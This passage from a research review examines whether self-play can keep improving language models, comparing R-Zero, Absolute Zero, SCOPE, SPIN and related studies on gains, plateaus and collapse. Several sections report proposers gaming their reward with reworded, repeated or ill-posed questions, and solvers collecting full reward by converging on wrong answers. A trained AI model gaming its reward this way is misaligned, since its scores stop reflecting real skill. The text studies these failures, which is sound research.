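Self-play can therefore replace a modest set of training problems, which saves people the work of writing them. For the forecast to hold, self-play must also keep helping after developers have used the human-written problems. R-Zero provides some evidence that self-play can add to the gains from those problems. Models that did self-play before training on labelled mathematics problems scored 2.4 and 3.7 points higher than models trained only on the labelled problems. This result comes from one small dataset, and a company with millions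 of problems might gain less.

### What produced the gains

Much of the improvement did not require a trained proposer. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver's role, the average score still rose to 45.4, achieving 80 per cent of the full gain. In R-Zero, questions from an untrained proposer produced about a third of the gain for the smaller Qwen model and two thirds for the larger one. A trained proposer may matter more as training continues, since *SCOPE* stopped improving after its first round when the researchers froze the proposer.

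Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. R-Zero's smaller model gained 5.5 points in the first round, then 0.4 and 0.6 in the next two. In *SCOPE*, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.5, 2.1 and 1.8 points in successive rounds, while Qwen3-8B gained 2.0, 2.2 and 1.2.

These systems are described as using "zero data", but their models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text. Many were base models, which can predict text but have had little training in following instructions or presenting answers, so they may know more than their first scores suggest. The 14-billion-parameter coding model in Absolute Zero began at 20.2 in mathematics, below the 23.9 of its 7-billion-parameter relative, and then rose to 43.0. Some of that increase probably came from learning to use knowledge it already had.

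On the tests in Absolute Zero, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 46.8 after self-play, almost the same as the 46.7 scored by Alibaba's own instruction-following version. Self-play reached that level without Alibaba's large set of examples, but it didn't go beyond it.

The size of a gain can depend on how the starting model is measured. The project page for *R-Zero* lists Qwen3-4B-Base at 37.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and at 51.5 after self-play. The later conference paper reports 50.6 and 55.5. The gain shrank from about 14 points to 5, mainly because the untrained model's new score was 13 points higher. The paper's abstract still reports a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning, though its results now show 4.81.

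### Transfer to other subjects

Absolute Zero provides some of the best evidence that skills learned through self-play carry over to other subjects. Its two main models trained on questions about code, yet they gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on existing coding problems. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because four of the six started from an instruction-following version that was already much better at mathematics. The other two started from the same coding model as the Absolute Zero model that gained 15.2 points, and they gained only 3.6 and 4.6. The tasks differed too, since these models practised writing code, while Absolute Zero also had to work out what a program would do without running it, which is closer to solving a mathematics problem.

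*SPIRAL* is a more surprising case, because its games teach no school mathematics. Any benefit has to come from general habits, such as considering each case in turn, or from better presentation of answers. Exposure to the games alone doesn't explain the result, since training against a fixed opponent failed. But that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from presentation. In Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues' multiplication experiment, presentation accounted for about a fifth of the gain. A similar control for *SPIRAL* would reward a model only for stating legal moves in the required format and then give it the same mathematics tests.

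*SCOPE* directly compares how well self-play and training on curated prompts transfer to other tasks. All three models improved at creative writing after self-play, while two of the three got worse after training on curated prompts. Self-play also led on short factual questions, which neither method had included in training, but only by 0.6 to 3.4 points. The models could still search for information when answering these questions, a skill that both kinds of training had rewarded.

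## Why the gains level off or collapse

Few self-play experiments with language models run beyond five rounds, and most of the longer ones stop improving or get worse. The best-documented case is R-Zero, which uses a majority vote to supply the answers and rewards the proposer most for questions on which the solver's answers disagree. Its developers ran it for four rounds on three model sizes. *R-Diverse* later ran it for five rounds on a larger model, and Li and colleagues ran it for ten.

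Other systems show how far the pattern extends. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call tools, which means choosing a function, such as a flight search, and filling in its arguments. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes Marvo, an agent that answers questions about images by writing code to examine them. For comparison, *EvoCoT* (2025) does not use self-play. It starts from a fixed set of questions and answers, and the model writes only the reasoning that connects them.

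| System | Parameters | Rounds run | Peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 0.6 billion | 4 | Round 1 | Fell from 27.4 to 25.2 (start: 16.8) |
| R-Zero | 1.7 billion | 4 | Round 2 | Fell from 39.2 to 38.3 (start: 32.7) |
| R-Zero | 4 billion | 10 | Round 3 | Fell from 49.1 to 34.6 (start: 46.2) |
| R-Zero | 8 billion | 5 | Before round 5 | Fell from 54.7 to 53.1 (start: 49.2) |
| Tool-R0 | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 5 | About round 3 | Flat or slightly lower |
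| Tool-R0 | 3 billion | 5 | None yet | Still rising at round 5 |
| Marvo | 4 or 7 billion | 8 | Round 5 or 6 on three of four tests | Visual search fell from 78.5 to 74.4 |
| R-Diverse | 4 and 8 billion | 5 | None yet | Still rising at round 5 |
| R-Quest | 4 billion | 10 | Round 10 | Best score rose only 0.3 points after round 5 |
| EvoCoT | 1.5 billion | 3 | Round 2 | No further gain |
| EvoCoT | 8 billion | 3 | Round 1 | Fell in rounds 2 and 3 |

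The gains can also end within a round. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, the solvers peaked after about 50 training steps. A second round added an average of 4.93 per cent for one model and 1.64 per cent for the other, and after that the results depended on model size.

Larger models seem to keep improving for longer. In Tool-R0, three rounds raised the average score of the 0.5-billion-parameter model from 15.5 to 30.6 and that of the 1.5-billion model from 24.9 to 47.8. The 3-billion model rose only from 44.0 to 48.5, but it was still improving two rounds later. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that small models reach the limit of what they know sooner. However, the 3-billion model also improved much more slowly, and after three rounds it was less than a point ahead of the 1.5-billion model. All these models are far smaller than those of the leading companies,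 and results from the four model sizes in R-Zero can't show whether a much larger model would avoid the decline or only postpone it.

*Tool-R0* also points to a conflict between the proposer and solver roles. When both roles shared one set of parameters, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 30.4 instead of 47.8. This conflict can't be a general explanation, since Absolute Zero improved with a single model in both roles. The better-supported causes lie in the questions, the answers and the variety of the solver's attempts.

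### Problems that only look different

A solver learns little if the proposer keeps setting it the same exercise. R-Zero has a penalty meant to prevent this, but it compares only the wording of questions, and only within the current batch. *R-Diverse* points out that the proposer can therefore avoid the penalty by repeating questions from earlier rounds or by rewording the same exercise. For example, finding how many chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 feet takes the same two equations as finding how many motorbikes and cars make up 35 vehicles with 94 wheels.

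*R-Diverse* measured repetition across rounds by having GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share of new questions that matched an earlier one rose from 71 to 84 per cent, even as the penalty for repetition fell. The paper describes this as cycling between kinds of question. The figures are consistent with cycling but don't prove it, because a proposer that stuck to one kind of question would also repeat itself.

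The suggested fix gives the proposer a memory of past questions. A separate model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, replacing details such as "apples" with x and y. An encoder then converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar solution methods get similar lists. The proposer loses reward if a new question is too close to any single past question or to past questions on average. Old questions also make up 30 per cent of the solver's training set, which helps the solver retain earlier skills.

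With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose for five rounds to 52.6, while R-Zero's fell back to 42.9, almost where it had started in that experiment. Removing the memory penalty and the old questions lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of solution methods lowered it by 2.1. But the advantage was much smaller when Li and colleagues tested the method in their own set-up. Its best score in five rounds was 49.8, which was 0.7 points above R-Zero's, compared with a gap of 3.5 points in the original paper.

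In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) measured the narrowing against a fixed set of topics. He grouped about 12,500 human-written problems into 128 clusters and assigned each generated question to the nearest one. Questions from the untrained model fell into 89 clusters, but R-Zero's fell into only 65. One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, more than a third of the total and nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of them asked for the smallest n at which 1 + x + ... + xⁿ, or a similar polynomial, is divisible by another polynomial. When the divisor is 1 + x + x², the answer is 2, and when it is 1 + x + x² + x³, the answer is 3, because the two polynomials are then identical.

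Mishra's method, Prism, rewards the proposer more for questions on neglected topics. It multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by 1 + 5e⁻ᵛ, where v is the number of recent questions in the question's topic cluster divided by the average for all clusters. A cluster with half the average number of questions gets a multiplier of about 4, and one with three times the average gets about 1.25. With Prism, the questions covered 107 clusters, and the ten largest clusters held 42 per cent of the questions, compared with 80 per cent under R-Zero.

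This large gain in variety brought only a small gain in skill. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, Prism scored 81.0 and R-Zero 79.6, a difference of seven problems. When Mishra changed the bonus factor from 5 to 1 or 8, Prism scored 78.3 and 78.8, both below R-Zero. The reward and the measure of variety use the same clusters, so part of the increase in coverage follows from the design of the reward.

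Li and colleagues found similar narrowing when they used GPT-5.6-Sol to group questions by underlying task. The five largest groups held 17 per cent of R-Zero's training questions in round one and 69 per cent in round five. R-Zero penalises repeated questions in proportion to the size of their cluster. Its measure of repetition had split the largest group into 22 clusters, which made the penalty far too weak.

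R-Quest uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compare each new question with eight others from the same batch, and gives the question no reward if any of them sets the same task. If a share p of the batch sets that task, the question passes with probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43 per cent when p is 10 per cent but only 6 per cent when p is 30 per cent. By round five, the five largest groups contained 24 per cent of the questions. Using 16 comparisons made the questions more varied but lowered the scores, possibly because it also penalised some harder variants of familiar exercises that were worth practising.

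All three papers diagnosed R-Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model. They make a strong case that its questions become less varied, but they are not independent evidence about other systems. This narrowing also doesn't seem to be the main reason for R-Zero's collapse, because R-Quest declined only mildly over ten rounds without its check for repetition, and its scores stayed above the starting model's. It collapsed when its check for flawed questions was removed instead.

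### Flawed questions and wrong answers

Many of R-Zero's questions have no correct answer because they leave out a condition or contradict themselves. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol examine 200 questions from each round and found that the valid share fell from 76.5 per cent in round one to 39.5 per cent in round five. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it keeps questions on which the solver's attempts partly disagree, and flawed questions reliably produce disagreement. After filtering, only 27.6 per cent of the fifth-round questions were valid.

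To test whether invalid questions contributed to the decline, the researchers took 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the invalid ones while changing their difficulty as little as possible. They then trained one copy of the model on the original set and another on the repaired set. The average score on seven mathematics tests was 46.5 with the original questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones, so the invalid questions caused part of the decline.

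The answers also get worse. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers, checked against GPT-4o, fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. The questions were getting harder, which makes the majority less reliable when the solver most needs a correct answer. Li and colleagues found that by round ten the majority was right on only 2 per cent of R-Zero's valid questions.

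Marvo shows a similar decline in a system that uses an answer only if the proposer and solver agree on it. According to a stronger model, the share of training questions with correct answers fell from 68.5 per cent in round one to about 59 per cent in round five and 43.6 per cent in round eight. Most of the system's test scores began to fall at about the same time. Two models trained from the same starting point can make the same mistake, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct as both models get worse.

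R-Quest trains the solver to reject flawed questions before self-play begins, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. A small share of these examples stays in the training set during self-play so that the solver keeps this skill. The proposer loses reward when most of the solver's attempts reject its question. From round four onwards, at least 94.5 per cent of R-Quest's questions were valid. In round ten, however, the solver's majority answers were right on only 55 per cent of valid questions, so R-Quest had slowed the decline in answer quality but not stopped it.

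Running code is a more reliable check, but it can also produce a wrong answer key. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a model to misread "at most 7" as "less than 7". The model then wrote questions and programs to answer them. For a question about how many of 3, 5, 7 and 9 are at most 7, the correct answer is 3, but the model's program returns 2. Python runs the program correctly, so the wrong answer goes into the answer key. This happened on all 431 such questions that the researchers could check in the first round of one run. Self-play never raised the share of correct answers above 3 per cent.

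When a model without the planted error wrote the programs, three rounds raised that share to between 23 and 58 per cent. Execution alone did correct mistakes about Python itself. For example, the starting model often predicted that Python would round 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to 54, the nearest even number. Running a program therefore shows what the code does, but not whether it matches the question.

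### A filter that prevented collapse

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues separated the effect of improving the reward from that of controlling which problems enter training, to see which worked better. A single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote Python programs and predicted their output. A filter much like Absolute Zero's admitted a program to the training pool only if two runs succeeded and gave the same result. With the filter off, almost any program could enter.

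The solver's reward came either from Python's output or from agreement among its own attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer had predicted. The researchers trained seven combinations, then repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operators, where every valid program returns a single whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

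| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python or interpreter | Own agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own prediction | Own agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own prediction | Python or interpreter | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
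| Python or interpreter | Own agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own prediction | Own agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, training succeeded with the filter and collapsed without it, whichever reward was used. The models trained without the filter also got worse at two related tasks, finding a program's input and writing code.

Even a solver judged by Python collapsed. Some Python programs print the items of a set, whose order can change between runs, or depend on something else outside the program. The recorded output is then only one of several possible outputs, so a solver that reasons correctly may still lose its reward. The small language has no such programs, and solvers judged by its interpreter stayed near their starting level without the filter.

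Solvers rewarded for agreement among their own answers fell below their starting performance in both languages. Ambiguous programs made it especially easy for them to settle on one answer and collect the full reward. Solvers could therefore earn more reward on bad problems than on good ones, so the bad problems didn't cancel out as noise.

Chen, Wang and Qu say that collapse is the default when either the filter or the link between reward and reality fails. The table supports a narrower claim, since the filtered runs did well even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement. But those runs still had an outside check, because programs were admitted based on running them in Python. The same filter would not work for R-Zero's word problems, which can't be executed.

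#### A small leak

The researchers next let through a fraction of the rejected programs, rewarding the solver based on agreement and the proposer based on its own predictions.

| Share of rejected programs admitted | Accuracy in Python |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The damage appeared in the training data long before it appeared in the test score, which showed almost no sign of it until the model failed. At a leak of 5 per cent, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training problems had grown from 0.16 to 0.44 before the failure. Reward gives no better warning, since *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* found that rewards rose over nine rounds while a measure of how much structure the problems contained remained unstable.

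A leak that starts later can also do harm. In another run, the filter stayed strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 per cent of the programs it would previously have rejected. At step 500, accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 under the strict filter. The same leak had only a mild effect when it was present from the beginning. This difference is hard to explain, though some of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

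#### A better-informed proposer can speed up the collapse

Counterintuitively, when the filter was off and the solver learned from agreement among its own answers, collapse came faster with a proposer judged by Python than with one judged by its own predictions. Pu and colleagues argue that the proposer judged by Python was better informed and wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge. The solver reached full agreement sooner, but nothing in its training required the agreed answer to be correct.

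The effect is on speed, since both runs ended near zero in Python. In the small language, however, the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The safer conclusion is that accurate feedback for one role doesn't protect a system when the other role gets none.

#### The ceiling in the stable runs

The filter prevented collapse but not a plateau. Late in the strictest run, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's new problems entered the training pool. The solver therefore had to learn mainly from old problems, so its progress slowed and then stagnated once it could learn little more from them.

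Loosening the filter did not fix the shortage of problems. The share of problems admitted stayed flat at leaks of up to 20 per cent and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the shortage came from the requirement that problems suit the solver's level. They suggest designing a better sequence of problems or occasionally adding problems from outside.

### When the solver's answers lose variety

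The proposer can run out of reward when the solver's answers stop varying. Entropy measures the variety of a model's output. It is high when many answers are about equally likely, and zero when one answer is certain. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because each update makes rewarded answers more likely. Part of this drop is ordinary learning, since a solver that has mastered a problem should answer it the same way every time. In entropy collapse, variety also disappears on problems the solver gets wrong.

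When all of the solver's attempts at a question agree, the solver learns nothing from it, and the proposer receives no reward in either R-Zero or Absolute Zero. This becomes more likely as the solver grows more consistent. If its most common answer to a question appears in 50 per cent of attempts, the chance that eight attempts all give that answer is only 0.4 per cent. At 99 per cent, the chance is 92 per cent. When nearly all of the proposer's problems earn zero, the rewards can't show which changes would make the problems more useful.

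In R-Zero, such a proposer can still earn reward by writing questions so unclear that even a confident solver gives different answers when asked repeatedly. This may be one reason flawed questions become more common, but the experiments described here did not test that.

Low variety in a model's answers can let a mistake persist even when the answer key is right. Chauhan and colleagues planted a second error that made the model count positions from zero, so it gave the third smallest number when asked for the second smallest in at least 99 per cent of its attempts. Training used only problems that the solver got right between one and seven times out of eight. If a correct answer appears once in 100 attempts, a set of eight will include one only 8 per cent of the time, so the filter discards most of the problems that could correct the error. In one six-round run the error barely changed, while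 in another it began to disappear after a slow start.

In Marvo, a larger system, self-play helped when it began early in training but added little after a long period of reinforcement learning. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* suggests the reason was lost variety, since entropy had by then fallen from 0.75 to about 0.4. The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the earlier training had already taught the same skills.

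*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that rewarding the solver for variety can keep more correct answers among its attempts when training rewards agreement. But the method has to work before variety is lost, since the paper offers no way to correct a wrong majority or repair a model that has already collapsed.

### Faults of design or of the closed loop

Many of these failures look avoidable with better design. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares words instead of tasks, and its filter favours flawed questions, but self-play requires neither. Repairing the questions raised the solver's score, and running each program twice prevented collapse in Python. AlphaGo Zero also trained in a closed loop but had none of these problems, because the rules of Go ensure that every position is legal and every result is correct.

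The argument against sustained gains is that a closed loop has no independent way to find its own mistakes. The fixes all bring in something from outside the loop. R-Diverse uses a separate code model, Prism uses a map built from human-written problems, R-Quest uses labels from a much stronger model, and Pu and colleagues use Python. Chengsong Huang, R-Zero's lead author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that the falling accuracy of self-generated answers is a fundamental problem for this approach.

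The experiment with planted errors shows how a proposer can miss the problems its solver needs. After learning the correct meaning of "at most", the model began to make a new mistake when the limit was not in the list. Asked how many of 3, 5 and 9 are at most 7, it might also count the 9. By round three, between 18 and 38 per cent of its answers to such questions were too high. Its proposer had set this kind of question only 4 times in 10,924 tasks. Chauhan and colleagues then prompted it to write more of them, but of the 2,061 tasks they could check, none were of this kind, compared with 27 per cent for the model without the planted error. The gap is partly artificial, because every example used to plant the error had included the limit in the list. But a naturally trained model could have similar gaps that nobody knows to look for.

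The forecast depends partly on whether self-play needs continuing outside help. A system that needs only a one-off contribution, such as a Python interpreter or a fixed set of labelled questions, could still improve without new human data. One-off help prevented collapse for ten rounds in R-Quest and for hundreds of steps in the filtered Python runs, which suggests that collapse is mostly a design fault.

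Plateaus are harder to blame on failed safeguards, because both of those systems reached one even with their safeguards working. Some evidence suggests that the systems needed new material. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for geospatial reasoning, nearly saturated after six rounds on a fixed set of queries but kept improving when the researchers doubled the set at each step. Liu and colleagues write in *SPADE* that PasoDoble, whose proposer draws on a store of pretraining knowledge, improved beyond the point where R-Zero levelled off.

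These results can't show that the material has to come from outside, because *RemoteZero* drew its extra queries from an existing dataset and did not test whether a proposer could have written equally useful ones. It is also hard to keep a curve rising by doubling the data at every step, since ten more steps would take about a thousand times as many queries.

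## Whether self-play adds ability or only sharpens what a model has

A common objection to self-play holds that its plateaus come from a limit that no redesign could remove. The argument has three steps:

1. A closed loop gets no information from outside.
2. Processing information cannot create more of it.
3. The loop can therefore only bring out what the model already took in during pretraining, its early training on human text.

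If the argument is sound, self-play can make a model more reliable but cannot widen the range of problems it can solve.

### The information argument

The first step holds for only some systems. R-Zero trains on its own majority answers, so its loop is closed. SPICE uses documents, which bring in new facts. Absolute Zero falls between the two because it checks each answer by running Python. But Python is a fixed program, and a perfect reasoner with Python's source code could predict every result.

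The second step is correct if "information" is meant in Claude Shannon's 1948 sense, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty and doesn't account for the effort of reasoning. Anyone who knows that two primes multiply to 8,633 already has complete Shannon information about them, because only 89 and 97 fit. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, the questions, answers and verdicts that a model derives from its own fixed weights add no Shannon information either.

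Self-play can add ability without adding information in Shannon's sense, because a learner with limited compute does not already know everything its rules imply. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet no player knows perfect play. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves, and after 40 days of training it was stronger than any human, although the rules already implied everything it had learned about the game. Mathematics is similar, since the axioms determine which statements have proofs, but finding the proofs still takes computation.

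The objection still sets a limit on what a model can learn through self-play. Reasoning from old text cannot reveal how patients respond to an untested drug. The reply based on Go also depends on having the right rules. A model that starts a closed loop with a false belief works out the consequences of that belief, as the model that misread "at most" did.

### Learnable information

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses a measure of information that depends on the learner. It builds on an idea called a two-part code. Suppose one computer has to send a dataset to another. It first sends a program that predicts the data, and then the corrections needed wherever the program predicts badly. A longer program may need fewer corrections. The best program P for data X minimises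 the total length in bits,

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average length of the corrections. Only programs that the learner could store and run are allowed. The length of the best program measures the learnable information, or reusable structure, in the data. The corrections measure what still looks random to this learner.

Data can be too easy or too hard to learn from. A very short program can reproduce a million sevens in a row without corrections, while reproducing a million coin flips takes a short program plus a million bits of corrections. There is almost nothing to learn from either. Useful data lies between these extremes, and its position depends on the learner. A page of long division might teach a small model a good deal and a large one nothing, while a page of research mathematics might be effectively noise for both.

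This differs from the medium difficulty that R-Zero rewards, because badly worded questions can earn that reward while containing little structure.

The position paper estimates learnable information by training a model on the data. It counts the bits needed to encode each word fragment when the model first encounters it, then subtracts the bits needed after training. A fragment that takes 5 bits at first and 2 bits later contributes 3. Fragments that the model could already predict contribute nothing, and neither does noise, such as a fragment that takes 5 bits both times.

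Two small experiments measured the learnable information in Absolute Zero's coding problems. In the first, stronger proposers wrote problems with more of it, and problems that asked for a program contained much more than problems that asked for an input or an output. As the solver grew larger, the measured amount rose and then fell, which the paper attributes to larger models memorising the data. In the second, which was the self-play run mentioned earlier, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily. The paper proposes three design conditions that should make it rise, but does not test them in a full system. The paper also warns that the measure is new and that some of the structure it counts may be useless for any task.

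Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then calculate how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. If the next round's text is no harder, that round has added nothing new.

Wang, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. The measure reached zero in round three. Accuracy peaked at 43.0 per cent in round four and fell to 28.9 per cent by round 15. They date the decline from round nine, but in their results accuracy was already 4.7 points below its peak in round eight. Across six methods, the measure dropped below a warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

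The timing fits a loop running out of new material, but it does not prove that this caused the decline. Other experiments found that R-Zero's questions and answers also get worse from round to round. The measure cannot detect this because it counts anything unfamiliar as new, so a nonsensical question in unusual wording would score well. Adding outside problems after the measure had reached its warning level raised the average on seven mathematics tests from 53.6 to 55.7, which is stronger evidence that the loop lacked new material.

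### Checking answers and producing them

A model that learns from its own output needs a way to find answers better than its usual ones. It can do this in many subjects because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking that 89 × 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication, while finding the two factors takes many divisions. A model may therefore be able to recognise solutions it rarely produces.

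Suppose a solver is right in 30 per cent of its attempts, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Then 27 per cent of all attempts are right and accepted, and 14 per cent are wrong and accepted, so about 66 per cent of accepted answers are right. If the solver learns to answer as it did in the accepted attempts, its accuracy rises from 30 to 66 per cent. If the checker accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the solver's accuracy would stay at 30 per cent.

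Further progress depends on the kind of mistakes the checker makes. If they are random, the solver reaches 90 per cent in the next round and over 97 per cent in the one after that. If the checker always accepts the same wrong answers, the solver stays at 66 per cent, because the only wrong answers it still gives are ones the checker accepts.

Self-improvement depends on a gap between checking answers and producing them, and the training loop can close that gap. Wang, Li and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues, 2024) for the explanation that self-improvement fails when this happens. With a majority vote, the gap is the difference between a single attempt and the vote, which disappears once all the attempts agree. With a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs, the gap lasts as long as the solver sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds.

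*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* notes that the gap between how hard a problem is to solve and how hard its answer is to check varies by subject. The gap is typically large in mathematics and very small in grammar correction, where finding the mistake is most of the work. In healthcare it may be reversed, with a treatment easier to propose than to evaluate. The gap can also be too large for the solver, because if no attempt succeeds, the checker has nothing to accept.

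### A ceiling by design

Some self-play methods have a ceiling because they train the model to match a fixed target. The best-known is SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, designed to get more out of an existing set of human answers. In each round, the previous version of the model answers the same prompts. The new version then learns to prefer the human answer y to the old version's answer y′. Training increases

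β[log p_new(y)/p_old(y) − log p_new(y′)/p_old(y′)],

where p is the probability that each version gives to an answer and β is a fixed setting. The new version then writes the answers for the next round.

The training signal comes from the difference between the model's answers and the human ones. Once the two sets are statistically indistinguishable, no change to the model can favour one over the other, and training stops. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that this match is the only optimum, and they acknowledge that a fixed human target limits performance. Before reaching that point, the method raised a model's average on a public leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16.

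Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert. If each round of training is perfect and β is at least 1, the statistical distance between the model and the human answers after k rounds is at most (1 − 1/β)ᵏ times the starting distance. With β = 2, at most an eighth of the distance remains after three rounds. They also prove a bound for a simplified version of the game, where halving the remaining error can take four times as many rounds. As with fictitious play, this bound applies to the average of all versions of the model, not to the latest one.

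Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their own variant of SPIN for six rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average on four benchmarks rose by 2.4, 0.7 and 0.4 points in the first three rounds and then levelled off. The formula explains why such a run must eventually stop improving, but it does not predict how fast this one should have improved, because they set β to 0.001, far below the range that the first bound covers. This explanation does not apply to systems such as Absolute Zero, which reward correct answers and have no expert to copy.

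### Does reinforcement learning widen a model's range?

Even with a sound checker, training might only make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Researchers have tested this mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on fixed sets of checkable problems using the same update as self-play.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva science and mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on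 the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses do not explain the base model's advantage at high k. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trend was the same in programming, where guessing is much harder. Raising the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32 improved the trained model slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at high k. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than the base model at every k. They left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

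ProRL (2025) became the main counterexample to the view that training only sharpens what a model already has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises ProRL's finding as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. Later work has supported parts of both positions.

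#### Evidence for sharpening

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper also found that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning, but a much larger gain came from better formatting.

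*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which methods models learned before reinforcement learning. Some were trained to reason forwards through a problem, some backwards, and some both ways. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on longer problems levelled off at about 60 per cent for the forwards-only models and 50 per cent for the backwards-only ones. Models trained in both methods learned which one suited each kind of problem and did better. Reinforcement learning improved how models chose between methods they had already learned, but models trained in only one method did not develop the other.

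Such selection can narrow a model's range. Suppose 70 per cent of problems need method A, the rest need method B, and a model uses A 60 per cent of the time whatever the problem. It solves 54 per cent of problems in one attempt (pass@1) and 99 per cent within eight (pass@8). If training raises its use of A to 95 per cent, pass@1 rises to 68 per cent, but pass@8 falls to 80 per cent because the model now rarely tries B. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that when each method is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem less likely to be solved.

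The theorem assumes that the set of methods is fixed, that each keeps the same success rate, and that the model chooses among them without regard to the problem. The models in *Select and Improve* that knew both methods violated the last assumption, because they learned which method to use on which problems. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen a model's range is therefore true of the mathematical model, but it does not settle the question for real language models.

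#### Evidence for new ability

A model can make real gains even as its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that most training is on problems the model can already solve. If a solver succeeds once in eight attempts, its true success rate is probably around one in eight, which makes its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can reduce the variety of the model's answers and so lower the score on other problems.

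In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. On two harder tests, pass@1 barely changed between the fifth pass and the twentieth, from 37.3 to 37.7, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2 to 70.6. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder tests. Their method gives each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, which makes the wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for other answers. The model would learn nothing from these problems under GRPO, which does subtract the average. The researchers then developed a selective method that gives most of the weight to these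 unsolved problems.

| Test | Pass@1: base | Pass@1: selective training | Pass@256: base | Pass@256: ordinary training | Pass@256: selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
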